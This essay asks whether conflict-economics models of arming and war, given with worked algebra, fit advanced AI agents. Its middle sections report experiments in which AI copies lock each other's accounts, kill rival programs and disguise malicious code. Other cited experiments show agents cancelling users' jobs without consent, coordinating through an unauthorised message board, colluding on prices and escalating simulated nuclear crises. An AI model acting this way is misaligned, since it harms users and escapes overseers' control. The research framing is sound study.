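# Do the assumptions of conflict economics hold for advanced AI agents?

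## What do the models assume, and how much arming do they predict?

Conflict economics studies what people do when they can take goods from each other as well as produce them. Its models describe rivals, usually two, who each divide their resources between production and arms. The arms may be weapons, but the same mathematics also covers lawyers and lobbyists. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) define conflict as a situation in which each side's spending works against the other's, unlike labour and machinery in a factory, which work together to produce an output. By that definition, two countries that arm against each other for decades are in conflict the whole time, even if they never fight.

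Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested action comes in two kinds, war and contract, and Vilfredo Pareto observed in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or taking what others have produced. Economists then spent most of a century studying contract and production. Trygve Haavelmo built a formal model of the choice between producing and taking in 1954, but it had almost no influence, and the subject grew quickly only around 1990, with the work of Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. Meanwhile, political scientists developed a theory of why wars break out, given how expensive they are.

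The models describe conflict between people or human institutions, such as tribes, kings, states and litigants. Advanced AI agents could differ from all of these, because they might read each other's code, run as thousands of copies, merge their goals or commit themselves to future actions. Whether they would arm more or less than human rivals depends on which of the models' assumptions produce the arming. A short algebraic derivation is enough to identify those assumptions.

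### Why rivals arm

The models assume anarchy, meaning only that no higher authority enforces contracts between the rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain why this leads rivals to arm. Without courts or police, the parties must enforce any contract themselves, and their ability to do so ultimately depends on a credible threat of force. Rivals therefore can't abolish their arms by contract, because they would need those arms to enforce it.

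How much they arm depends on what arms can buy. Write G1 and G2 for the two sides' arming, meaning the resources each spends on the ability to seize or defend goods, whether or not a fight follows. A contest function is a formula that turns these two amounts into each side's chance of winning. The most common one is the ratio form:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and side 2's chance is 1 − p1. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, which is how strongly a lead in arms raises the chance of winning. If side 1 has twice the arms of side 2, it wins about 67% of the time with m = 1 and about 59% with m = 0.5. As m approaches zero, its chance approaches 50%, however large its lead. Modellers usually keep m at 1 or below, because above that the rivals may have no stable pair of choices.

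Only the ratio of arms matters in this formula, so ten tanks against five give the same odds as a thousand against five hundred. (Other contest functions exist, including one that uses the difference in arms instead.) One natural way to derive the formula is to suppose that luck multiplies each side's arms by a random factor and that the side with the larger product wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, this gives exactly the ratio formula, and less luck means a higher m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest function when they wrote, so m is best treated as a value that the modeller chooses.

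The simplest use of the formula is a contest over a fixed prize, P, which exists whatever the rivals do. Each pays for its arms out of its own pocket. Side 1 expects to gain p1 × P − G1, and it will keep adding arms until one more unit raises its expected winnings by no more than the unit costs. When both sides hold the same amount G, an extra unit of arms raises the chance of winning by m/(4G). Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

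mP/(4G) = 1, and so G = mP/4.

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each side arms with 25, so together they use up half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50 on average, so each comes out with 25 after subtracting its arms. If neither had armed and they had shared the prize equally, each would have had 50.

### The baseline result

A fixed prize leaves out the main cost of arming, which is that soldiers and weapons-makers could have been producing something. The baseline model puts it in. Two equal rivals each have resources R. Each turns G of them into arms and the remaining R − G into goods, one for one. All the goods go into a common pot of size 2R − G1 − G2, and the winner takes the pot. Side 1's expected payoff is therefore

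p1 × (2R − G1 − G2).

An extra unit of arms now has two effects. It raises side 1's chance of winning the pot by m/(4G), as before. It also makes the pot one unit smaller, a loss that side 1 bears only if it wins, and with equal arms it wins half the time. At the point where neither side wants to change its choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

(m/4G) × (2R − 2G) = 1/2

Multiplying out gives m(R − G) = G, and so

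G = mR/(m + 1).

With R = 100 and m = 1, each side puts 50 into arms. This leaves 100 goods in the pot instead of 200, so each side expects to end with 50 instead of 100. Neither side gains an advantage, since their chances are even, just as they would be with no arms at all. Less is wasted when the contest is less decisive. At m = 0.5, each side puts 33 into arms and expects to end with 67.

If one side arms with 50, the other does best by arming with 50 too. Suppose side 2 arms with 50. If side 1 matches it, side 1 has an even chance of winning a pot of 100, for an average payoff of 50. If side 1 cuts back to 25, the pot grows to 125, but its chance of winning drops to one in three and its payoff to about 42. If side 1 goes up to 60, its chance rises to about 55%, but the pot shrinks to 90 and its payoff is about 49.

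Now suppose the two sides have promised each other not to arm, and side 2 keeps the promise. If side 1 arms with a single unit, it wins the whole pot of 199, almost twice what it would get by keeping the promise too. An agreement to limit arms also leaves an incentive to cheat. If both sides agreed to hold only 10 units each, they would end with 90 apiece, but a side that broke the agreement and armed with 35 would expect about 121.

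This also holds when the rivals are unequal. Suppose one has 140 units of resources and the other 60, and both are equally good at producing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each side's arming depends on the average of their resources, so with m = 1 both put 50 into arms and expect to end with 50. The poorer side has then put 83% of its resources into arms and the richer side 36%. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The result weakens if the rivals dislike risk or if each side's goods become more useful in combination with the other's.

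A more robust result is that, when property is insecure, the less productive side arms more because it gives up less output by doing so. If one side is four times as productive as the other and m = 1, the less productive side holds twice as many arms and wins two times in three.

### Settling without a fight

The equations for arming so far are the same whether rivals fight over the goods or negotiate a split, provided they are indifferent to risk. Such rivals value an even chance at 100 goods the same as a settlement that gives them 50. The two cases differ once fighting destroys some of the goods. Let the survival share, s, be the fraction of the contested goods left after a fight. The rivals arm, observe each other's arms, and then negotiate, and they fight if the talks fail.

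In the first case, two rivals are sure that talks will fail. Side 1 expects p1 × s × (2R − G1 − G2). Destruction reduces what an extra unit of arms can win and the value of the goods given up for it by the same proportion, so s drops out of the calculation. Each side therefore puts 50 into arms, however destructive the war will be. With s = 0.5, each expects to end with 25.

Both sides would rather share the 100 goods than fight over the 50 that would survive. To do so, they need a rule for dividing the goods given the arms each side holds. One rule is to divide them in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Side 1 then gets a share p1 of the undamaged pot, as in the baseline problem, so each side again puts 50 into arms and ends with 50. Settlement prevents the destruction but does not reduce arming.

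The rivals might instead treat war as the fallback and split the gain from avoiding it equally. Each side first gets what it would have expected from fighting, and then half of what the settlement saves. Side 1's share of the pot becomes

s × p1 + (1 − s)/2.

Arms affect only the first term. The same calculation as before, with that term scaled down by s, gives

G = smR/(sm + 1).

If half the goods would survive a war, each side arms with 33 and ends with 67. If only a tenth would survive, arming falls to 9. If war would destroy nothing, arming returns to 50. Under this rule, the prospect of a more destructive war does reduce arming, because more of the bargain is about sharing the goods saved by avoiding war, and arms give no special claim to those.

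Splitting the gain equally has stronger theoretical support. When rivals are indifferent to risk, John Nash's bargaining solution and the other standard symmetric solutions give an equal split, and so do some models of back-and-forth offers. But economic theory doesn't require rivals to use it. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, treats the rule for dividing the gain as a norm that could give the rivals' arms any weight from zero up, and finds that arming rises with that weight.

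In the fixed-prize contest, rivals who follow the norm of dividing the prize by winning chances can arm more heavily in peace than in war. Take a prize of 100, with m = 1 and half the prize surviving a fight. Rivals who expect to fight arm with 12.5 each. Rivals who expect to settle arm with 25 each, because they are competing for an undamaged prize and each unit of arms still uses the same resources. They are still better off, with 25 each after subtracting arms, compared with 12.5 for rivals who fight. Someone who judged danger by counting weapons would therefore wrongly conclude that the peaceful case was the more dangerous one.

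A norm that gave arms no weight would be best, because then nobody would buy any. But either side can reject a settlement and fight, so neither will accept less than it expects to get from fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see some hope in norms against threats, which could reduce arming without changing who gets what, though they doubt that such norms could ever replace arms entirely.

Rivals could sometimes keep the peace without arms or an enforcer. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, model a single encounter in which both sides know everything relevant and each keeps its own output unless one declares war. In this model, unarmed peace can hold if war is destructive enough and the two sides' resources are similar enough, but it never holds if war destroys nothing.

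In the baseline case, if all output is open to seizure, an agent that arms slightly and attacks an unarmed neighbour gets nearly 200 × s, where s is the share of goods that survives. Peace would have given it 100, so attacking leaves the agent better off if more than half the goods would survive.

That calculation assumes, however, that an armed agent has to fight to profit. If it can bargain instead, and the two sides split the gain from avoiding war equally, a token force facing an unarmed neighbour is worth three quarters of the pot when s = 0.5, or about 150 goods. Unarmed peace is therefore harder to maintain where threats work, because an armed agent can profit without the destruction a war would cause.

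Arms that nobody uses can deter attack as well as provide bargaining leverage. Robert Powell, in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, and identifies conditions under which neither attacks. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) adds a feedback loop. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gets less out of the status quo, so it has less to lose from a war. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, which makes the status quo worse for the rival too.

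### Why rivals fight

If settling leaves both sides better off, a model has to explain why they would ever fight. Much of the later work starts from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so any split that gives both more than $30, from 31–69 to 69–31, is better for both. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, then any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals the total cost of the war.

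Anarchy means that no higher authority stops states from fighting, but it does not explain why they would choose a wasteful way of settling a dispute over a less wasteful one. Each side's expectation of gaining from war does not explain this either, since each could gain more from the right settlement. Fearon asks what could keep rational leaders, each acting for a unified state, from finding that settlement or sticking to it, and gives three possible answers.

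One is private information, together with a reason to misrepresent it. If both parties to the $100 dispute are certain they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information ought to reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one of them knows something the other does not. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, except that a weak or unwilling party gains by claiming to be strong and determined, so the claim is not credible even when it is true. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain.

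Secrets about strength work in much the same way. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not easily share this, because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare assertion and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A side can convince its rival by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but the most persuasive signals often make war more likely.

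Fearon's other main answer is that two sides may agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. If whoever strikes first in the $100 example wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them $55. Both would be better off with a 50–50 split than with an open fight, but neither has a reason to keep to it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. More plausibly, they narrow the range of workable bargains and make every other problem worse.

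A power shift, meaning a foreseeable change in the rivals' relative strength, creates a similar difficulty. The rising side would like to promise that it will not press its advantage later, and cannot make the promise stick, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still can. What it fears, on Fearon's account, is less a future attack than the peace terms it would have to accept. (Rivals may also fight to remove each other for good and save the cost of arming in later years.)

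Fearon's third answer, and the one he finds least convincing, is that some things cannot be divided. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, for example. But one side can usually compensate the other with money or with concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Rivals for a throne could toss a coin weighted to match their chances in a war, which would give each the same chance of winning the throne without the destruction. They can't rely on this because the loser of the toss may choose to fight rather than give up the throne peacefully. The argument is hard to fault, and it leaves two of Fearon's three explanations.

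Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, each side generally has a fair idea of what the other can do, yet some civil wars last for decades. Britain's leaders were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but they became more willing to fight as they learned that they could not live with his demands. Both cases are hard to explain if better information always leads to a bargain.

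In *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. They identify situations in which war could happen, but chance partly determines whether it does.

### Arming and fighting have different causes

Powell points out that much formal work on war treats fighting as costly and arming as free. The baseline model, by contrast, treats arming as costly and doesn't require any fighting. Something that prevents wars therefore doesn't necessarily reduce arms. Assuming that it does would be a serious mistake when analyzing AI agents, because some of their unusual abilities concern information and others concern commitment.

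In the baseline model, each rival knows the other's resources, the decisiveness of the contest and the value of the goods, and sees the other's arms before talks begin, so neither can bluff. Each still acquires 50 units of arms. Perfect honesty or perfect insight into each other's intentions would change nothing, because the model already assumes both. Private information can explain why armed rivals end up fighting, but the rivals in this model arm without it.

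An enforceable agreement could eliminate arming. Suppose the two rivals could sign a contract that sets arms at zero and carries a penalty larger than the 99 goods a cheat would gain. Both would sign, arming would fall from 50 to zero, and each would end with 100 goods. A contract that fixed the division of the goods regardless of each side's arms would work equally well, because arming would no longer increase either side's share. A settlement reached after arming does much less to reduce it. The rivals in the previous examples could already make such settlements, backed by their arms, and they still spent a third or a half of their resources on weapons.

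An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) traces the bargaining theory of war back to Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining: a legal framework of liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. The rivals in the baseline model have perfect information, but without a legal framework each ends up with half of what it could have had.

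Better-informed rivals do not always arm less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a result by Karl Wärneryd in which two sides arm more when both know the value of a prize than when only one does. So openness between rivals could raise arming even while it makes a fight less likely.

In the baseline model, rivals arm only if they can't make enforceable agreements. In some other models, they may stay unarmed even without such agreements. Unarmed peace can sometimes hold when war would be ruinous. Rivals who interact repeatedly may also keep arming low by threatening to retaliate against a cheat, although Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that in some models a longer future makes rivals arm more.

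The table sets out what each assumption contributes, with figures for R = 100 and m = 1.

| Assumption | Effect on arming | Effect on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival is one rational actor | Each side arms up to the point where more would not pay | Makes war a puzzle, since both sides could gain by settling |
| Ratio contest function with a fixed m | Sets the amount: G = mR/(m + 1), or 50 each | Sets the odds from which bargaining starts |
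| No enforceable agreements | Necessary: a binding ban would bring arming to 0 | Allows wars over first strikes and power shifts |
| Full information | None needed to explain arming: rivals arm with 50 despite it | Rules out war by bluff or miscalculation; private information brings it back |
| Fighting destroys goods (s below 1) | None if rivals expect war or divide by winning chances; lowers arming to 33 at s = 0.5 if they split the gain equally | Gives both sides a reason to settle |

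## Do AI agents behave as single, rational actors?

Conflict economics treats a country as one player with one budget and one aim. Real countries contain tax evaders, draft dodgers and ministries with their own interests, but economists leave them out to keep the algebra manageable. This affects the predictions, because a divided rival usually arms less than a united one.

### Free-riding inside a group

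In the fixed-prize contest, each of two united rivals arms with mP/4, which is 25 when the prize P is 100 and m = 1. Suppose instead that each rival is a group of n members. Every member decides alone how much to add to the group's arms and pays for it personally. If the group wins, the members share the prize equally. An extra unit of arms still raises the group's chance of winning by m/(4G), where G is now the group's total, but the member who buys it collects only P/n of the winnings. Setting that member's benefit equal to the cost gives

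(m/4G) × (P/n) = 1, and so G = mP/(4n).

A group of ten therefore spends 2.5 in total on arms, a tenth of what a united rival would spend. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, derive the same formula from a model of a contestant, such as an athlete, who does all the work and hands part of the prize to a manager. The contestant's effort is proportional to the share he or she keeps.

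Free-riding normally hurts a group, but here it helps both. Two divided groups each expect to end with 47.5 after paying for their arms, compared with 25 each for two united rivals. If only the first group unites, it spends 8.3 on arms and the second spends 0.8. The first then wins about 91% of the time and expects to end with 83, while the second expects 8. If the second also unites, both spend 25 on arms and expect to end with 25. Each group therefore gains by uniting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed divided. States unite their members through taxes and conscription, which don't let individuals choose whether to contribute, so it is tolerable to model a state as one actor.

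The result also depends on whether members arm with shared resources or their own. In the baseline model all output goes into the common pot, so a member who makes weapons instead of goods gives up output that the whole group would have shared. The member bears only 1/n of that loss and gets only 1/n of the benefit, so group size doesn't change the best choice and the group still arms with 50. Free-riding reduces arming only where members can hold back something of their own, such as savings, leisure or their lives.

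A copy group, meaning many running instances of the same AI system, could be united without taxes or conscription. If every copy wants the same outcome and doesn't care which copy enjoys it, each values a win at the full P, and the group arms as a united rival would. The assumption of unity would then fit the copy group better than it fits a state, and the group's greater unity would raise arming in the fixed-prize contest. The increase would be smaller than the jump from 2.5 to 25, because states already suppress much of their free-riding.

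This argument holds only if the copies share a goal, and shared weights (the numbers that training sets in a model) don't guarantee that. Two identical copies that each want credits for themselves have opposed interests. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. A group's arms are also a public good, so copies that each look after their own payoff could leave others to contribute, much as people do.

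### When copies fail to act as one

Even agents with the same weights and the same stated goals can fail to act as one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed. They tested five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

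The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An agent's ability is therefore a poor predictor of how well a team of such agents will work together.

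To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program as a whole, and when they noticed that it was harming patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. When the analysis controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The same behaviour appeared in the recommender task but explained less of the gap there. The researchers call this behaviour diffusion of responsibility. It resembles free-riding, but the agents had no savings or leisure to protect. Each coder kept to its own module, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

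Such a failure is easier to fix than selfishness. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably fix it. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work succeeded more reliably. A group of copies that neglected its defences in this way could fix the problem by making one member responsible for them. A group may also arm more than a single rational actor would if some copies have the job of building weapons and none has the job of asking whether the weapons are worth their cost.

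Agents that serve different people are even less like a single actor. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for the same resource. They compared one agent serving every user with separate agents for each user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens (the units AI companies use to measure model usage), and the budget was too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

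Some of the loss came from agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, about two thirds of the agents in teams of four acted at all, but only a tenth of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. This is about as close as the experiment comes to seizure, and runs in which it happened usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

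These team behaviors can change with the agents' instructions. In a clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. However, the users' interests in that setting were mostly compatible, and better instructions were enough.

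Agents with identical weights can still have incompatible goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software on the same machine. Their instructions differed only in which programming language to use, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours they locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own malicious code as another agent's work. In the terms of conflict economics they were arming, because they diverted effort from the rewriting to seizing and defending the machine.

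In 120 runs per model, the conflicts ended very differently from one model to another. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end at all. Some truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not reliably make models better at settling such conflicts, though it can let them use force sooner.

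For the purposes of conflict economics, an actor is a set of agents that share one goal, regardless of which model they use or how many machines run it. Two copies of the same model are separate actors if they work for competing companies, even though they reason alike, while a thousand copies working for one company might count as a single actor.

### Whether copies cooperate

Thinking alike may still affect how rivals treat each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that separately run OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public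 listings to match each other's prices to the penny. A price war wastes profits much as an arms race wastes goods, so rivals that can avoid price wars might also avoid arms races.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) directly tested whether similarity produces cooperation. It used a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each of nine language models how similar its decisions were to the other player's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%.

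The other three did not follow the pattern. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated mostly discussed their own payoff and seldom the other player's welfare. They tended to argue that a similar player would probably choose as they did, which left mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the likely outcomes. Philosophers dispute whether this argument is sound, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

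Kundu and colleagues turn the reasoning into a formula, and it applies readily to arming. Suppose that a rival considering more arms expects the other to make the same change with probability b. If the other does, the odds stay even and the extra arms are wasted. They improve the odds only in the remaining cases, so in the fixed-prize contest

(1 − b) × mP/(4G) = 1, and so G = (1 − b)mP/4.

At b = 0.8, arming falls from 25 to 5. In the baseline model it falls from 50 to 10, and in both models it reaches zero at b = 1. Inside a group, the same reasoning raises arming. A member who believes that all the others will match its contribution no longer gains by leaving the work to them, so a group of ten selfish copies would raise its arming from 2.5 back to the full 25. Two rival companies running the same model might therefore arm less against each other, but each might arm more against an outsider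 running a different one.

It is unclear how far this finding can be relied on. Some models in the experiment responded even to random similarity scores, which suggests that a rival could win their trust with an invented number. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. The game offered only two choices, with modest payoffs, whereas a rival in an arms race can cheat slightly.

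Wording also affects how models treat copies of themselves. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a simulated economy where each instance pays for its own upkeep and shuts down when its credits run out. GPT 5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if a "continuation" of itself would receive 10,000 extra credits. It almost never did so for a "fork" of itself, even though the two descriptions differed only in that word. When the researchers told Sol that they would run the test many times and measure its average credits, it became much less generous, even to copies. An agent reasoning from similarity would do roughly the opposite.

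GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any other model's credits as highly as its own, and began to favour copies of itself only when the researchers described the repeated test. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models have no settled dispositions in this area, so their results may not carry over to other situations. The results pose a difficulty for conflict economics, because economists can't apply a two-rival model without knowing how many rivals there are, and in these tests the number changed with the noun used.

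Copies can also be too much alike to work together well. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that telling models they face a copy helps them in games that reward making the same choice, but can hurt them in games that reward making different ones. An army needs both kinds of cooperation, because its members must sometimes act together and sometimes do different jobs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with eight jobs to fill crowded into the same option. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini, but made no difference for Haiku. A group of copies could probably learn to divide up its work with methods as simple as this.

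### Spending more than the models predict

Even a united actor may choose badly, as people do in contests. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 laboratory studies in which players spent money on a chance to win a prize, under the ratio formula with m = 1. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than a rational player would. The median excess was 72%, and in some studies the average player lost money.

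With a prize of 100, an excess of 72% would mean that each rival spends 43 instead of 25 and ends with 7 instead of 25. That figure is too high for two rivals, because the excess grows with the number of players. In one experiment in the review, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Two human rivals might therefore spend about 32 on arms.

Part of the excess comes from mistakes. Confused players pick an amount roughly at random, and the more money they hold, the more likely that amount is to be too high. Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, for which the rational amount is 22.5. Players who held 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players who held 40 spent 21.0. Some players also enjoy winning. When the prize was worth nothing, more than 40% of players still paid for a chance to win it. In a later survey, Sheremeta adds another motive, wanting to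 come out ahead of the other players.

There is little direct evidence on whether language models do the same. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveyed comparisons between models and people and found no published comparisons for contests of this kind, or for all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays and the highest bid wins. Evidence from related games suggests that models follow theory more closely. In a game that rewards guessing a fraction of the average guess, models came closer than people to the theoretical answer. In ordinary auctions, GPT-4 showed the winner's curse, winning by overestimating what the object was worth, but its bids were otherwise close to the theoretical optimum for a cautious bidder.

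Teo suggests that models have read the solutions to famous games and reproduce them, while people have to improvise. If so, a model in the standard contest would arm with 25 where a person arms with 32, and replacing people with AI agents would reduce arming slightly. The suggestion applies only to games whose solutions are in the training data, which excludes real rivalries. It fits *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared models from several providers. But knowing the theory does not make a model a good strategist. *Not Yet* (2026) finds that people beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, though this game tests only how players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, not how many arms they buy.

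Outside textbook games, agents can put far too much effort into competing. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's requests made sense as an attempt to get ahead of the others, even though nearly all of them were wasted.

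### Models in simulated crises

More researchers have tested whether models fight than how much they arm. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and an attack by either side ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither side attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the other side attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each set of rules.

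With two agents and no known end date, 65% of the games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. Adding a third agent raised the figure to 81%. Letting the agents send non-binding public messages lowered it to 42.5%. When Chupilkin announced that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Game theory predicts this, since an agent that expects an attack in the last period has reason to attack in the one before, and so on back to the start. The models held off for 1.7 periods on average in those games, slightly longer than the theory predicts. So a high rate of war isn't by itself evidence of irrationality. These payoffs reward a first strike and offer no way to divide anything, so they leave out the bargaining that makes war puzzling in Fearon's account.

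Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models more options for settling. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, which did not have to match their actions. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides had a record of doing what they announced, conflict sped up instead of slowing down.

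The headlines about this study overstated it in places. Models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). They used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games, according to a blog post by Payne quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but full strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. The more telling finding for conflict economics is that models never used any of the eight options for making concessions in the 21 games, even when they were losing, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Because war was so costly, Fearon's bargaining range should have been wide.

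Payne had language models act out a Cold War drama, and they may have followed the usual plot of such dramas. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All these experiments concern fighting, and no model had to choose how much of an economy to devote to weapons.

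### Preferences that favour conflict

An agent can be perfectly rational and still want things that make conflict worse. Spite is the simplest case. Suppose that each side values its own goods minus α times the other side's, so that α = 0 is ordinary self-interest and α = 1 means caring only about being ahead. In the baseline model, an extra unit of arms is now worth more, because it both wins goods and denies them to the rival. It also costs less, because part of the lost output would have gone to the rival. The point where neither side wants to change its arms becomes

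Solving (1 + α) × (m/4G) × (2R − 2G) = (1 − α)/2 for G gives G = (1 + α)mR / ((1 + α)m + 1 − α).

With R = 100, m = 1 and α = 0.5, each side puts 75 into arms instead of 50 and ends with 25 goods instead of 50. As α approaches 1, both sides put everything into arms. Spite also makes fighting more likely. In Fearon's $100 dispute, a self-interested party accepts anything above $30. With α = 0.5, it accepts only offers above $43, and at α = 1, an even split is the only division that neither side considers worse than fighting.

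The same formula covers goodwill when α is below zero. If a side values its rival's goods half as much as its own, it arms with 25. If it values them equally, as Fable did with credits, it does not arm at all. Developers could lower α by training an assistant to be considerate. They could raise it by training agents against each other in games that one side must lose, because such games reward an agent as much for a rival's loss as for its own gain. An agent might then keep seeking its rival's loss in situations where both sides could win.

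Rivals that like risk arm less, but they are harder to keep at peace. Suppose each side values x goods at x², so that it prefers an even chance of 100 goods to a certain 50. If both sides expect to fight over the pot, each arms with mR/(m + 2), which is 33 instead of 50, and produces more, because a bigger prize now appeals to it more than a better chance of winning. Now suppose the pot holds 100 goods, of which 80 would survive a fight. Each side values an even chance of 80 as much as a certain 57, and no split of 100 gives 57 to both. They would do better by tossing a coin for the undamaged pot, if each could trust the other to hand it over after losing, which is the difficulty that Powell identified.

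Training that rewards only the best of many attempts, or only the winner of a tournament, could produce a taste for risk, because a bold strategy that usually fails will then score better than a steady one that always comes second. A developer who judged agents by how few weapons they built would see these agents as an improvement on their predecessors until a war broke out.

The effect of inconsistent choice is harder to put into a formula, because it depends on what an agent is inconsistent about. Purely random choice pulls arming towards half the agent's budget. An agent with a budget of 100 that chose completely at random would spend 50 on arms on average. That is twice the rational amount in the contest for a prize of 100, but equal to the rational amount in the baseline model with m = 1. Random choice therefore raises arming most among rivals whose budgets are large compared with what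 they are fighting over.

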